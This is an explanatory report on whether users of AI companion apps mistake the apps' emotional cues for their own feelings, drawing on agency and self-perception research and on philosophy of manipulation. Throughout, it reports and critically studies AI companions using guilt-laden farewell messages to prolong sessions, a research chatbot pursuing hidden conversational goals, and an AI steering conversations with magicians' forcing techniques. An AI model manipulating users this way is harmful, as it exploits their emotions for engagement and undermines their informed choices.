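# Whether people mistake an AI companion's emotional cues for their own feelings

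## What it means to mistake an outside cue for one's own feeling

People learn what they feel partly from evidence, such as a racing heart, a tight throat or the sound of their own voice. Some of that evidence comes from outside them and can mislead them. Psychologists have played volunteers fake heartbeats and altered recordings of their own speech, and some volunteers took these as signs of what they felt. AI companions are chatbots and voice systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They bring the same problem into daily life because they constantly produce emotional cues. An emotional cue is any signal that expresses or describes an emotion, such as a tone of voice, a smile, a heartbeat, a choice of words or a label.

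A person might chat with a companion app for half an hour, then type that it is time for bed. The app replies that it will miss them, and they feel a pang and stay another twenty minutes. They could be mistaken about their own feelings in three different ways, or not at all. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between the three mistakes.

### Three errors

Mistaken ownership is taking a signal produced outside oneself for one's own bodily or expressive signal. It is hard to commit in this exchange. The message arrives under the app's name, and nobody reads "I'll miss you" and believes they typed it. The error needs a channel where people expect to find themselves, like a watch that displays their pulse or an earpiece that plays back their voice. (Research on the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and through them events in the world, deals with a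 close relative of this error.)

Mistaken cause means attributing a real feeling to something that did not produce it. For example, a user may feel a pang at something the companion says and conclude that they have grown deeply fond of it. If the pang came from a sentence that would have stung almost anyone, that conclusion is wrong. But feelings usually have more than one cause. The sentence may sting only people who are already lonely, in which case a user who blames loneliness is partly right but overlooks the effect of the sentence. This makes mistaken cause hard to demonstrate, because a researcher has to show both that the feeling would have been weaker without the cue and that the person attributes it to something else.

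An adopted label is a description of one's own feeling taken from another person or a machine. Suppose the app adds that the user sounds sad to be going. The user had felt something closer to guilt, or slight awkwardness about being rude, but now calls it sadness. Adopting a label is a mistake only when the label doesn't fit, since a friend sometimes describes a person's feeling better than that person does.

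Whichever of these happens, the pang is the user's own feeling, just as the sorrow is the audience's own when a film score makes them cry. The question is usually what the user believes caused it. That belief matters because a user who thinks "I must be attached to this companion" has a reason to stay, and perhaps to pay for a subscription, while one who thinks "that line would work on anybody" can feel the same pang and close the app.

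### Feelings, and how people read them

Arousal is bodily activation: a faster heart, quicker breathing, sweating palms. Fear, anger and excitement share much of it, so a person can't tell from arousal alone which one they are feeling. An emotion is a fairly short episode directed at something, such as guilt about leaving. A mood lasts longer and often has no particular object, so it is easy to explain wrongly. Interoception is sensing one's own body from within, such as feeling one's heart beat without touching the wrist. A companion's sentence mostly doesn't compete with interoception as a faked heartbeat does, because it gives the person no reading of their body, only a reason to react and sometimes a name for the reaction.

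In self-perception theory, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people also work out their own states as an observer would. When the inner signs are weak or ambiguous, they look at what they have done and infer the attitude or feeling behind it. According to the reference entry *Self perception theory*, Bem's argument began with observers who heard a recording of a man praising a tedious task. Those who believed he had earned one dollar for the praise thought he had enjoyed the task more than did those who believed he had earned twenty. This matched what people in an earlier experiment had reported about themselves after receiving those sums. Since the observers had no access to anyone's inner life, the people in the earlier experiment may not have needed access to their own to reach the same conclusions.

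James Laird extended the idea to emotional expression. He had participants tense particular facial muscles until their faces formed a smile or a frown, without telling them that he wanted to produce those expressions. They reported feeling happier when smiling and angrier when frowning.

For the farewell, the theory implies that the user's response matters more than the app's message. A user who answers "I'll miss you too" out of politeness and then stays could infer affection from both actions. They could see their own behaviour accurately and still mistake its cause by overlooking what prompted it.

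The theory that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour has a known weakness. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper asked people to write essays against their own opinions and gave them an inert pill, which the experimenters described as causing tension, relaxation or nothing. Among those who had freely agreed to write, people who expected tension did not shift their opinions toward the essay, and people who expected relaxation shifted more than those who expected no effect. If people inferred their attitudes only from their behaviour, the description of the pill should have made no difference. The usual explanation is that writing the essay made people uncomfortable, and those who could blame the pill felt no need to change their minds. So attitudes also depend on bodily feelings and on what people think caused them.

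### What AI companions are

The best-known companion apps include Replika, Character.ai, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) distinguishes them from general-purpose assistants because they sell an ongoing, emotionally expressive relationship. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which reward longer use. The boundary is loose, since people can also confide in an ordinary assistant every night, and the term "AI companion" covers that use too.

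In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

AI companions convey emotion mostly through text. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, audited six systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika, with ten prompts each. They recorded warm and affirming phrasing (Claude told a lonely user "you matter"), personal names and biographies, and replies that appear gradually, as if someone were typing. They overstate their case when they treat the gradual typing as purely a design choice, because language models do generate text piece by piece. Their audit relied on one researcher's reading of the screens, so they could list the cues but not measure their effects on users.

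Voice and images add more cues. Character.ai advertises millions of characters and voices made by its users. De Freitas and colleagues describe hooks that companions use when a user says goodbye, including an offer to show the user a selfie.

### Three things that can be hidden

Although a companion can conceal that it is an AI, this is seldom the problem on companion apps, because users generally know what they downloaded. Knowing this does not stop them from feeling something. Bhat and Long cite research in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. A user who feels a pang but knows and says that a program wrote the message has made no error about the source.

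People can know where a cue comes from without knowing its purpose. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates this with the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers understand roughly how the pictures work and that the authorities use them to discourage smoking. If it came out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures and their effect on smokers would be the same. An AI companion's "I'll miss you" may be similar, because the user takes it as an expression of the relationship, while the company may have kept it because it lengthens sessions.

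Finally, the user may not know that the sentence they are reading is part of a technique. De Freitas and colleagues found that emotional appeals timed to the moment a user leaves are common in popular companion apps.

In practice, people can notice either the purpose or the technique of manipulation without noticing the other. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that flags manipulative tactics and separately names the hidden incentives they may serve. One person who tried an early version described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." Conversely, a customer can recognise a salesman's flattery without knowing which product earns him a commission. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, argues that not knowing which AI systems are in use, and for what purposes, can make emotional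 manipulation worse.

All this makes covert influence hard to count. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of American adults in which 22% of those who used large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, said they had felt manipulated. That figure excludes any influence that users didn't notice, and it may include some users who suspected manipulation where there was none.

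Whether a company hides its purpose is also separate from whether a user mistakes the cause of a feeling. Users can make that mistake when nobody has concealed anything, because people are not very good at tracing their feelings. They can also correctly say "that message made me feel guilty" when the company has completely hidden its purpose.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

In this report, "covert affective manipulation" means steering someone through their emotions while the source, purpose or technique is hidden from them. Philosophers disagree about whether all manipulation is hidden. If it is, the word "covert" is redundant.

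Susser and colleagues define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The target doesn't notice the influence, or can't readily notice it because the manipulator has undermined assumptions that normally hold. A persuader offers reasons or incentives, and a coercer removes every acceptable alternative, but in both cases the target knows what they are responding to. In their account, the manipulator must also intend the influence to be hidden, and the influence must work.

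Guilt trips are an obvious difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are rather hard to miss, yet people ordinarily call them manipulative. One of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested ends with the open appeal "Please don't leave, I need you!" Susser and colleagues accept that such open appeals aren't manipulation. On their view, if you know that someone is working on your guilt, you have been moved by a bad reason if you could resist and coerced if you couldn't. Some philosophers require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, which would cover a plea for company whose real purpose is revenue, but not a teenager openly nagging for a new phone.

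Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. Klenk borrows the case of Janice, whose father opposes her trip to New York and repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels terribly guilty and cancels. Her father's pressure is open, but it still looks like manipulation. Klenk also argues that whether an act is manipulative should depend on the person who does it. If manipulation had to be hidden, the same act would stop being manipulative whenever the target saw through it.

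Klenk defines manipulation as aiming to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, while disregarding whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence, but dropped "careless" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested lazy people rather than cunning ones, and now calls the account the indifference view.

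The argument about the lucky target is strong, but Susser and colleagues can weaken it. They separately define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, so a scheme can qualify even if one target sees through it. Klenk's account is so broad that it counts parents as manipulators when they hurry a small child along without explaining why. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong.

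The indifference view is easier to apply to AI companions because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to conceal anything. A model may produce "I'll miss you" because its training text is full of tender goodbyes, without any employee choosing the line. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation unless someone intended to hide the influence. Klenk would call it manipulation if the company tunes its product to keep people talking and doesn't care whether the replies give them any reason to stay.

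The definition of manipulation also affects what the psychological evidence can show. If manipulation is hidden influence, showing that users misunderstand what influenced them is part of showing that someone manipulated them. But on Klenk's view, a user could know exactly what caused the pang, resent it, stay anyway, and still be the target of manipulation.

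## Theories of the sense of agency

Psychologists have studied mistakes about agency for decades. People sometimes feel that they caused something they had no part in, and sometimes don't notice that they caused something. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives the example of buttons at pedestrian crossings. A survey in New York found that most of these buttons do nothing because timers control the lights. Yet people press them, see the lights change and rarely suspect that the button had no effect.

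Agency differs from ownership. If someone lifts your arm, you still feel that the arm is yours, but not that you raised it. Research on agency mostly concerns how people judge who did something, rather than whose signal they are sensing, so it bears only indirectly on whether people mistake a fake heartbeat for their own.

### The comparator model

The comparator model started as an account of how the brain controls movement, and researchers later adapted it to explain why people feel in control. Suppose someone wants to switch on a lamp:

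1. The goal sets a desired state, in which the finger has pressed the switch and the lamp is on.
2. The brain works out a motor command, the signal to the muscles that should bring this state about.
3. As the command goes out, the brain keeps a copy of it (the efference copy).
4. From the copy, the brain predicts how the arm will move and what the person will feel, hear and see.
5. The brain compares this prediction with what the senses report. If they match, the person feels that they switched on the lamp. If the lamp stays dark, or a different one comes on, the feeling weakens.

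The brain also compares the prediction with the goal, which lets it correct a movement before it goes wrong. It then compares the result with the goal, which lets it try again. In the standard version of the model, only the comparison in step 5 produces the sense of agency.

The model helps explain why people can't tickle themselves, since a touch that the brain has predicted feels weaker. It also fits experiments with distorted feedback. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews studies in which volunteers moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. They were more likely to attribute the hand's movement to someone else when it differed from their own.

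If the sense of agency came only from step 5, people could not feel it until they saw the result. Chambon and Haggard's work suggests that some of it arises earlier. In the experiments they describe, participants pressed a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before the arrow, the experimenters flashed another one too briefly for participants to notice. Participants felt more control over the colours when the hidden arrow had pointed the same way as their key press, although the colours were no more predictable. To rule out the possibility that participants had simply noticed they were responding faster, the experimenters changed the timing so that a matching hidden arrow slowed them down. Participants still reported more control after a matching arrow. People seem to feel more control over an action that is easy to choose, even when their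 actual control is the same.

*An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hila, 2025) raises a problem of scale for the comparator model. The model deals with brief movements, but people also care whether they control how they spend their evening or their life. Someone who scrolls through a feed until two in the morning gets the predicted result from every swipe, so the model can't distinguish the scrolling from an activity the person would endorse.

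### Apparent mental causation

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed a theory that gives the motor system a much smaller role. In their example, a person looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and sees it move. If this happened again, the person would probably start to feel that they were moving the branch. They argue that the same process occurs with people's own arms and legs. A thought comes to mind, the limb moves, and people infer that the thought moved it.

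The inference depends on three conditions. The thought must come shortly before the event (priority). It must fit the event (consistency), so thinking of the branch moving would not make a person feel responsible if something else moved instead. And no rival cause can be visible (exclusivity), so the person would not feel they had moved the branch if they saw someone shaking the tree.

Wegner and Wheatley tested the first condition in their "I Spy" study. Each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate posing as another participant. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small toys. They had to stop about every 30 seconds, and each then rated how much they had intended the stop, on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop".

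The student heard words such as "swan" through headphones and believed that the confederate was hearing different words, but the confederate was actually hearing instructions. On four occasions, the confederate steered the cursor to a particular object and stopped there. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds, or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

On average, students rated these forced stops as 52% intended. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards, as the theory predicts (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p < .05). Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the words alone drew students' hands towards the objects. When the confederate left the stopping to the student, the cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object if the student had just heard it named, and 7.83 centimetres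 from it if the word referred to something not in the picture. The difference was not significant.

This famous result rests on rather little data. The confederate could not always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 students gave usable ratings at each time point, and only eight gave all four. The average rating is also hard to interpret. Students rated the stops they were free to make as just 56% intended, which suggests that they were often unsure who had done what. They also had their hands on the board throughout, so a rating of 52% may mean they thought they and the confederate had stopped together. That is a much smaller mistake than believing they had done something another person did alone.

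The opposite mistake, crediting someone else with one's own actions, may be easier to produce. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys with a confederate's fingers on top of theirs. The students were told to sense the confederate's tiny muscle movements and answer simple questions for the confederate, who couldn't hear the questions and made no relevant movements. Students answered correctly 87% of the time, so the knowledge was their own, but they credited the confederate with 37% of the influence on the answers. They underestimated their own part because the confederate was a plausible cause of the answers.

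Wegner and Wheatley also argue that the feeling of willing an action is always an inference of this kind, and that unconscious processes actually cause the action. Their experiment can't support so general a claim, because it shows at most that the feeling can be wrong, much as an optical illusion shows that sight can be wrong. They accept that the feeling often matches what happened.

### Feeling, judgement and the measurement of time

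The two theories are easier to reconcile if "agency" covers two things. Moore separates the feeling of agency, a faint background experience of control that accompanies ordinary movement, from the judgement of agency, the considered belief that "I did that". The two can differ. If you are alone in a room and something you do has a completely unexpected result, the result may not feel like your doing, but you will probably conclude that it was, since nobody else is there. The comparator model is mainly about the feeling, while Wegner's conditions seem more like rules for the judgement.

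Researchers can ask people for their judgements of agency, but the feeling of agency is harder to measure because people barely notice it. The usual indirect measure is intentional binding. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people voluntarily press a key and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they really are. When the movement is involuntary, the effect disappears or reverses. Experimenters measure the effect by asking people where a rotating clock hand was at each event, or by asking them to estimate the interval in milliseconds.

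Whether binding measures agency is now in serious doubt. Gentsch and Synofzik (2014) argued in *Affective coding* that binding reflects a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what the cause was. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) cites experiments in which people showed binding between mechanical causes and their effects, and others in which voluntary and passive movements produced the same amount of binding. According to *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026), predictability and attention can also produce binding, and people's binding scores often do not correlate with their own reports of control.

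*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a set of meta-analyses in *Psychological Bulletin*, defends the measure, describing binding as reliable and quantitative. However, a measure can give consistent results without measuring what its name suggests. Binding is reasonable evidence that a person has connected two events, but on its own it is weak evidence that they felt they had caused either one.

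### Combining cues

Moore describes an experiment that gave both theories some support. Participants pressed a key that produced a tone with either high or low probability. When the tone was likely, binding occurred even on trials where no tone sounded, so prediction was enough. When the tone was unlikely, binding occurred only if it sounded, so participants must have been using the result.

Findings like this led Moore and others to propose that people combine several cues to agency and give more weight to the reliable ones. Statisticians have a standard way of doing this. Each cue supplies an estimate, and each estimate has a variance, σ², which measures how much it would scatter if the same situation came up repeatedly. The weight of a cue is the inverse of its variance divided by the sum of the inverses for all the cues:

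$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

To get the combined estimate, multiply each cue's estimate by its weight and add the results.

Suppose a person judges their control over a cursor on a scale from 0 to 100. Based on the feel of their hand, the estimate is 80, with a variance of 100. Based on the picture on the screen, it is 20, with a variance of 400. Each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is 0.01 for the hand and 0.0025 for the screen. Dividing each inverse by their sum, 0.0125, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, and the person feels mostly in control. If the hand then goes numb with cold, the variance of its estimate might rise to 1,600. The weights would become 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate would drop to 32, even though the two separate estimates haven't changed.

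Moore gives a real example similar to the numb hand. People with schizophrenia tend to predict the results of their own movements less reliably, and in one study they relied more on sight than other people did when judging their actions.

The formula gives the least variable estimate available if the cues are unbiased and their errors are unrelated. However, a cue that is wrong in the same way every time has a low variance, so it gets a high weight unless the person has some other reason to distrust it. People may not follow the formula strictly. Gentsch and Synofzik suggest that they also give extra weight to cues that flatter them.

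### Goals instead of predictions

Theories that combine cues keep the comparator as one source of evidence among several. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* that the comparator is unnecessary. On their account, people feel agency when the result matches what they wanted, and the brain needs no separate prediction based on the motor command.

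The two accounts are hard to tell apart because people usually predict the result they want. Schreiner and colleagues separated them by giving people false feedback. Sixteen people in each of two experiments slid a pen across a tablet, with their arm hidden under a cloak, to send an invisible cursor into a target on a screen. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the experimenters sometimes showed the wrong colour. The accounts then make different predictions about trials on which the hand missed:

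| What the hand did | What the screen showed | Agency if predictions matter | Agency if goals matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Hit | High | High |
| Hit | Miss | Low | Low |
| Missed | Hit | Low | High |
| Missed | Miss | High | Low |

Participants rated their responsibility for the target's colour from "no control" to "full control". The ratings depended on whether the goal was achieved, so people who missed still felt in control if they saw green, but not if they saw red. In the first experiment, the data were about 10<sup>116</sup> times more probable under the goal account than under the comparator model.

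The second experiment included larger misses, in case the earlier ones had been too small for the brain to register. The goal account again explained the results far better, though prediction may have had a small effect. For the largest misses in the main analysis, the estimated effect of accurate feedback was 6.85 points, compared with 19.21 for feedback that matched the goal. For the smallest misses, accurate feedback had made almost no difference. But when Schreiner and colleagues tested directly whether the size of a miss affected the ratings, they found evidence that it did not.

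That enormous ratio compares only two of the possible explanations. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that a self-serving bias, the habit of taking credit for good results and disowning bad ones, would produce the same pattern, because every result that people wanted was also a good one. Participants may also have used the rating scale to report success rather than authorship. Someone who throws a dart and misses the board knows who threw it, but would hardly claim "full control".

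A defender of cue combination could also reply that hiding the arm made the movement cue unreliable, so people sensibly ignored it. Schreiner and colleagues answer that no experiment can refute the comparator if its weight can drop to zero whenever a result contradicts it. They are right to ask for a test that its defenders agree on in advance. A first step would be to measure how accurately people can sense their own hidden movements before collecting any ratings.

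### Choices that someone else has steered

People can be wrong about whether they caused a result, and also about how they came to choose an action. Kong complains that researchers have almost ignored this second error, and distinguishes agency over decisions from agency over movements and over the results of those movements.

Magicians have been less neglectful. They use techniques known as forcing to lead a spectator to a particular card while the spectator feels free to take any of them. Toida sorts these techniques by where the magician intervenes:

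- A magician can make one option more likely. Pailhès and Kuhn (2021), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, recall that Alfred Binet noticed in 1894 that most people offered three objects in a row take the middle one. The spectator really does choose, but the magician has tilted the odds.
- A magician can disconnect the choice from the result. In the criss-cross force, the spectator cuts the deck wherever they like, but the position of the cut has no effect on which card the magician reveals. Many spectators still feel that they controlled the outcome.
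- A magician can decide afterwards what the choice meant. *Would you be impressed*, a paper on magic and chatbots, gives the question "Which color is safe: red or black?" If the viewer answers red, the magician takes "safe" to mean that the red cards stay in play. If the viewer answers black, the magician takes it to mean that nobody will have to pick a black card, throws the black cards away and is left with the red ones anyway.

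Toida's paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment. Its most useful point is that "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "nobody guided me" are three separate beliefs. A spectator who takes the middle object is right that they decided and probably right that they could have chosen something else, but wrong that nobody guided them. This error is closer to mistaking the cause of a choice than to mistaking whose choice it is, since the choice is the spectator's own. Toida adds that people may lose the feeling of authorship once they recognise the influence or it becomes too strong.

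Toida reports a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues in which an AI system used magicians' forcing techniques to steer a conversation towards a target chosen in advance. Participants still reported relatively high agency. A person's report that they chose freely is therefore poor evidence that they weren't influenced. It isn't evidence of manipulation either, because people also report choosing freely when they did.

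### Telling a computer what to do

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) examines a more ordinary arrangement, in which a person gives an instruction and a machine carries it out. It reports two online studies, with data analysed from 35 and 47 people.

In the first study, a key press produced a beep, then a synthetic voice called a direction and a square moved that way. Participants showed binding between their key press and the beep, but not between the voice and the square's movement. Didion and colleagues worried that the task was too artificial, so they made the second study a small game. Participants pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved in that direction to win or lose ten points. In one condition participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other they pressed the space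 bar and the computer picked at random.

Binding again appeared for the computer's first response but not for the ghost's movement, whichever key people used. In their explicit judgements, though, people mostly said that they had caused the ghost to move when they had chosen the direction, and that they hadn't when the computer had picked it. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over what a computer ultimately does for them, but will claim agency on reflection if their instruction was specific. They recommend that designers prompt users to reflect on their responsibility, because users won't sense it intuitively.

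The judgements are more convincing than the interval estimates. The second interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, so participants were timing the gap between two machine events. Weak binding there doesn't show what they felt about the link between their own key press and the ghost. The analysis also used residuals, the errors left after a statistical adjustment for interval length. Residuals normally average zero across a data set, so they are better evidence that the first interval seemed short compared with the second than that either seemed short in itself.

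Didion and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people acted jointly with a computer. The participants did not show the binding found between human partners, but they judged that they had caused the outcome when someone told them they had. People apparently believe what others tell them about their own agency, at least when they have little other evidence.

### Emotion

Nearly all of these experiments use tones, coloured patches and cursors, which evoke little emotion. In 2014, Gentsch and Synofzik found it surprising that theories of agency had largely neglected emotion. Most of the existing work on emotion and agency is about whether people feel more agency over good results than over bad ones.

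When researchers ask people directly, they usually report more agency over good outcomes than bad ones. Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, found this pattern for harmonious and discordant sounds, emotional faces, and success and failure in gambling and movement tasks. The usual explanation is self-serving bias. People with depression often show the reverse, blaming themselves for failures and crediting their successes to something else. Wegner and Wheatley explain both patterns without appealing to vanity. People generally picture success when they act, so success matches their earlier thought and feels like their own doing, while depressed people picture success less often.

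Findings from indirect measures are less consistent. Kaiser and colleagues found some studies in which bad outcomes reduced binding and others in which they made no difference. Some researchers found that good and bad outcomes affected binding differently only when people could predict which was coming, and others only when they couldn't. A later meta-analysis, summarised in Fundação Bial's *did you know the control you feel influences your action*, found stronger binding overall for good outcomes, but the reverse in some moral or physically unpleasant situations. Given the doubts about binding, these findings may reflect how people connect events more than how responsible they feel.

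Researchers have studied mood much less than outcomes. Kaiser and colleagues cite one experiment in which a stressful procedure left people's ratings of their own agency unchanged, and a few in which good moods increased intentional binding and bad moods reduced it. This is too little evidence to tell whether someone who is lonely or upset judges their own agency differently.

In all this research, emotion is either a result of an action or a background to it. Kaiser and colleagues ask whether emotion changes the sense of agency, and whether agency changes how people respond to emotional events. There is very little research on whether people feel that they produced or controlled the emotion itself. The comparator model is difficult to apply here because its predictions come from a copy of a motor command, and people don't normally become sad by sending a command to their muscles. The theories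 can therefore suggest whether people would mistake an AI companion's emotional cues for their own feelings, but they can't settle the question.

Gentsch and Synofzik describe one proposal that comes closer. On this view, the brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as the faster heartbeat that comes with preparing for something difficult, and emotions arise from those predictions. A person's own actions help the brain predict such changes, which would connect agency directly with emotion. But Gentsch and Synofzik admit that nobody has worked out exactly how emotional states would combine with the other cues.

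There is slightly more evidence about thoughts. Kong cites an experiment in which participants believed they were triggering a sound, either with a movement or with a particular thought, and reported about as much agency in both cases. So people can feel agency without moving if they believe something in their mind had an effect. But people can usually summon a thought when asked, which is seldom true of guilt or affection.

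## What these theories predict about an AI companion's cues

Researchers have barely tested theories of agency on the emotional cues of AI companions. The five predictions below are inferences from those theories and from research on how people explain their feelings, not published results.

1. People seldom take a cue in the companion's own voice or text for their own signal. They often do so when the cue reaches them through a channel they think of as theirs, such as a heartbeat display, a playback of their own voice or a message that software has drafted for them.
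2. People credit the feeling that a cue stirs to a prominent and plausible cause, such as their relationship with the companion, rather than to the design of the product.
3. A cue has less effect once people notice that it comes from outside.
4. Starting, steering and configuring a chat makes people feel more like its author, whether or not it gives them control.
5. People notice and resist cues that clash with the situation more than cues that match their mood.

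### What researchers have measured

Most research on agency and technology is about movement. Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues (2022), in *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, reviewed systems ranging from robotic limbs to autocomplete. In their view, people feel agency when they intend an outcome, voluntarily move to bring it about, and then get it. They therefore left out passive technology such as music recommendations. But a companion's sad message is more like a sad song picked by an algorithm than like a robotic thumb. Most designers of the systems they did include had not considered agency when building or evaluating them.

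Reviews of human-robot interaction come closer to companionship. For *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) found 22 empirical studies published between 2011 and early 2024. Only seven measured the sense of agency, and five of those used intentional binding, which may not measure agency at all. The others asked about autonomy, meaning whether people felt they were acting willingly and being true to themselves. The review excluded digital assistants without a body and found little work on long-term effects.

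Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *The sense of agency in human-AI interactions*, describe research on AI systems that adapt to changes in a person's sense of agency as "practically non-existent". They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling and inferring that sense in natural settings. A companion can therefore adjust its tone to a user without anyone having a good way to track how the user's sense of control changes.

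The result could also depend on the measure used. *Working with an online artificial partner enhances implicit and reduces explicit sense of agency* reports that an artificial partner lowered people's ratings of their own agency but raised an indirect measure of it. The paper's explanation is that ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while indirect measures reflect how strongly they link an action to its effect. Ratings matter more for AI companions because the errors are mostly false beliefs about where a feeling came from.

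### Cues in the user's own channel

Wegner's condition that no rival cause be visible implies that people are more likely to mistake a companion's cue for their own feeling when it comes through a pulse display than through a message. A message shows the companion's name, which identifies another possible cause, but nothing on a pulse display suggests any source except the wearer's heart.

Drafted words are a less obvious case, because the user knows that software is helping. Cornelio and colleagues imagine someone translating a document with a tool that completes sentences. The person approves a suggestion that differs from the sentence they had in mind. After many such approvals, the person no longer feels assisted and thinks "I translated this document". This example is hypothetical, but it's easy to imagine the same thing happening with an apology to a partner. Someone who approves "I've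 felt distant from you lately" may later remember it as their own account of their feelings.

Cues can also move from one channel to the other. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion the researchers had built, without being told its goals for each conversation. One participant said she had started using exclamation points because Day used them. Someone who picked up the same habit without noticing its source, and who judged their own mood partly by how they typed, could mistake the punctuation for a sign of their own enthusiasm.

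### Explaining the feeling

People can only attribute an experience to causes they think of, and they rarely think of a product's design during a conversation. Day's software kept a psychological profile of each participant and a list of goals for future chats. One participant's list included exploring the roots of their guilt. If that participant noticed that the chats kept returning to guilt, they could have attributed this to their own character or to a growing intimacy with Day, but they could not have known about the list. Their character was still part of the true explanation, because the software had based the list on things they had said.

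Half of the participants sensed that Day had an agenda before the researchers revealed anything, but they tended to describe it as Day's own. After seeing the goals, one concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation", without mentioning the people who built Day. When Day seemed upset, another thought, "I just hurt this AI's feelings, I need to make up for it." Her guilt was real, even though Day may not have felt hurt. Such remarks are weak evidence of what people believe, since people also say that a printer hates them without meaning it literally.

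To explain this habit, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) argue in *Noosemia* that fluent, surprising language leads users to attribute intentions and an inner life to a system whose workings they can't follow. They compare the user to a spectator at a magic show who knows there is a trick and is enchanted anyway. They did not set out to test the idea, and they based it partly on their own experiences with chatbots.

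The theories predict that a cue has less influence once people notice its source. Users of an AI companion usually know already that it wrote the message, so they are more likely to newly notice the message's purpose or technique. In theory, noticing this should weaken the conclusion they draw from a feeling, much as people drew a different conclusion from their discomfort when they could blame a pill, but it won't necessarily weaken the feeling itself.

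Yun and colleagues' interviews fit that distinction fairly well. After learning the goals, 11 participants looked again at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them, and three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence it. But 16 still credited Day with responding to them, and described those moments as meaningful because of how they had felt and acted at the time. Yun and colleagues say that the disclosure changed how all 22 saw their chats, though one participant insisted that it didn't matter "at all". The disclosure came after the chats ended, so the study can't show whether it would have weakened the effect of later cues. One man preferred not to know because he expected to spend future chats "looking for, like, hooks".

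### Taking part in the chat

A user who names a companion, chooses its personality and opens the conversation has usually thought about the kind of reply they want before it arrives. When the reply fits, two of Wegner's conditions for the user to feel like its author are met. Schreiner's account, in which people feel agency when they get what they wanted, also suggests that the user would feel agency here. But the user's settings may change only the companion's manner, not whether it is designed to keep them talking.

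*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) studied a more ordinary creative tool at Google DeepMind. Before making an image, story or video, the tool asks the user questions and shows its assumptions so the user can edit them. Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried it, and all said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. On a scale where 3 meant no change, their average ratings were 4.09 for overall agency, 3.22 for feeling that the work was their own, and 2.75 for willingness to claim public credit for it. One participant, who had chosen from a set of options at every step, no longer knew "if this was what I wanted in the first place".

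So people may feel in charge of a process without regarding the result as theirs, and the prediction is more plausible for feeling in charge than for feeling ownership. The study was also very small, and the tool's controls worked. A proper test would give some users companion settings that do nothing and see whether they still felt in charge.

Kong makes a seemingly opposite prediction. If an AI system suggests a choice, people should feel less strongly that the decision originated with them, but just as responsible for the outcome. Kong's proposed experiment uses strong suggestions from an identified AI agent, so participants could see another possible cause of their decision. People may be less likely to notice a suggestion when it answers a question they asked. Researchers could test this by giving people the same suggestion either unprompted or in reply to their own question.

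Some of Day's users worked hard to stay in charge of the conversation. One answered Day's questions with her own "so that he would work for me, not me for him". She may well have controlled what they talked about, since Day did not necessarily achieve its goal. Her sense of control would be mistaken only if she also believed that nothing was steering Day's side of the conversation.

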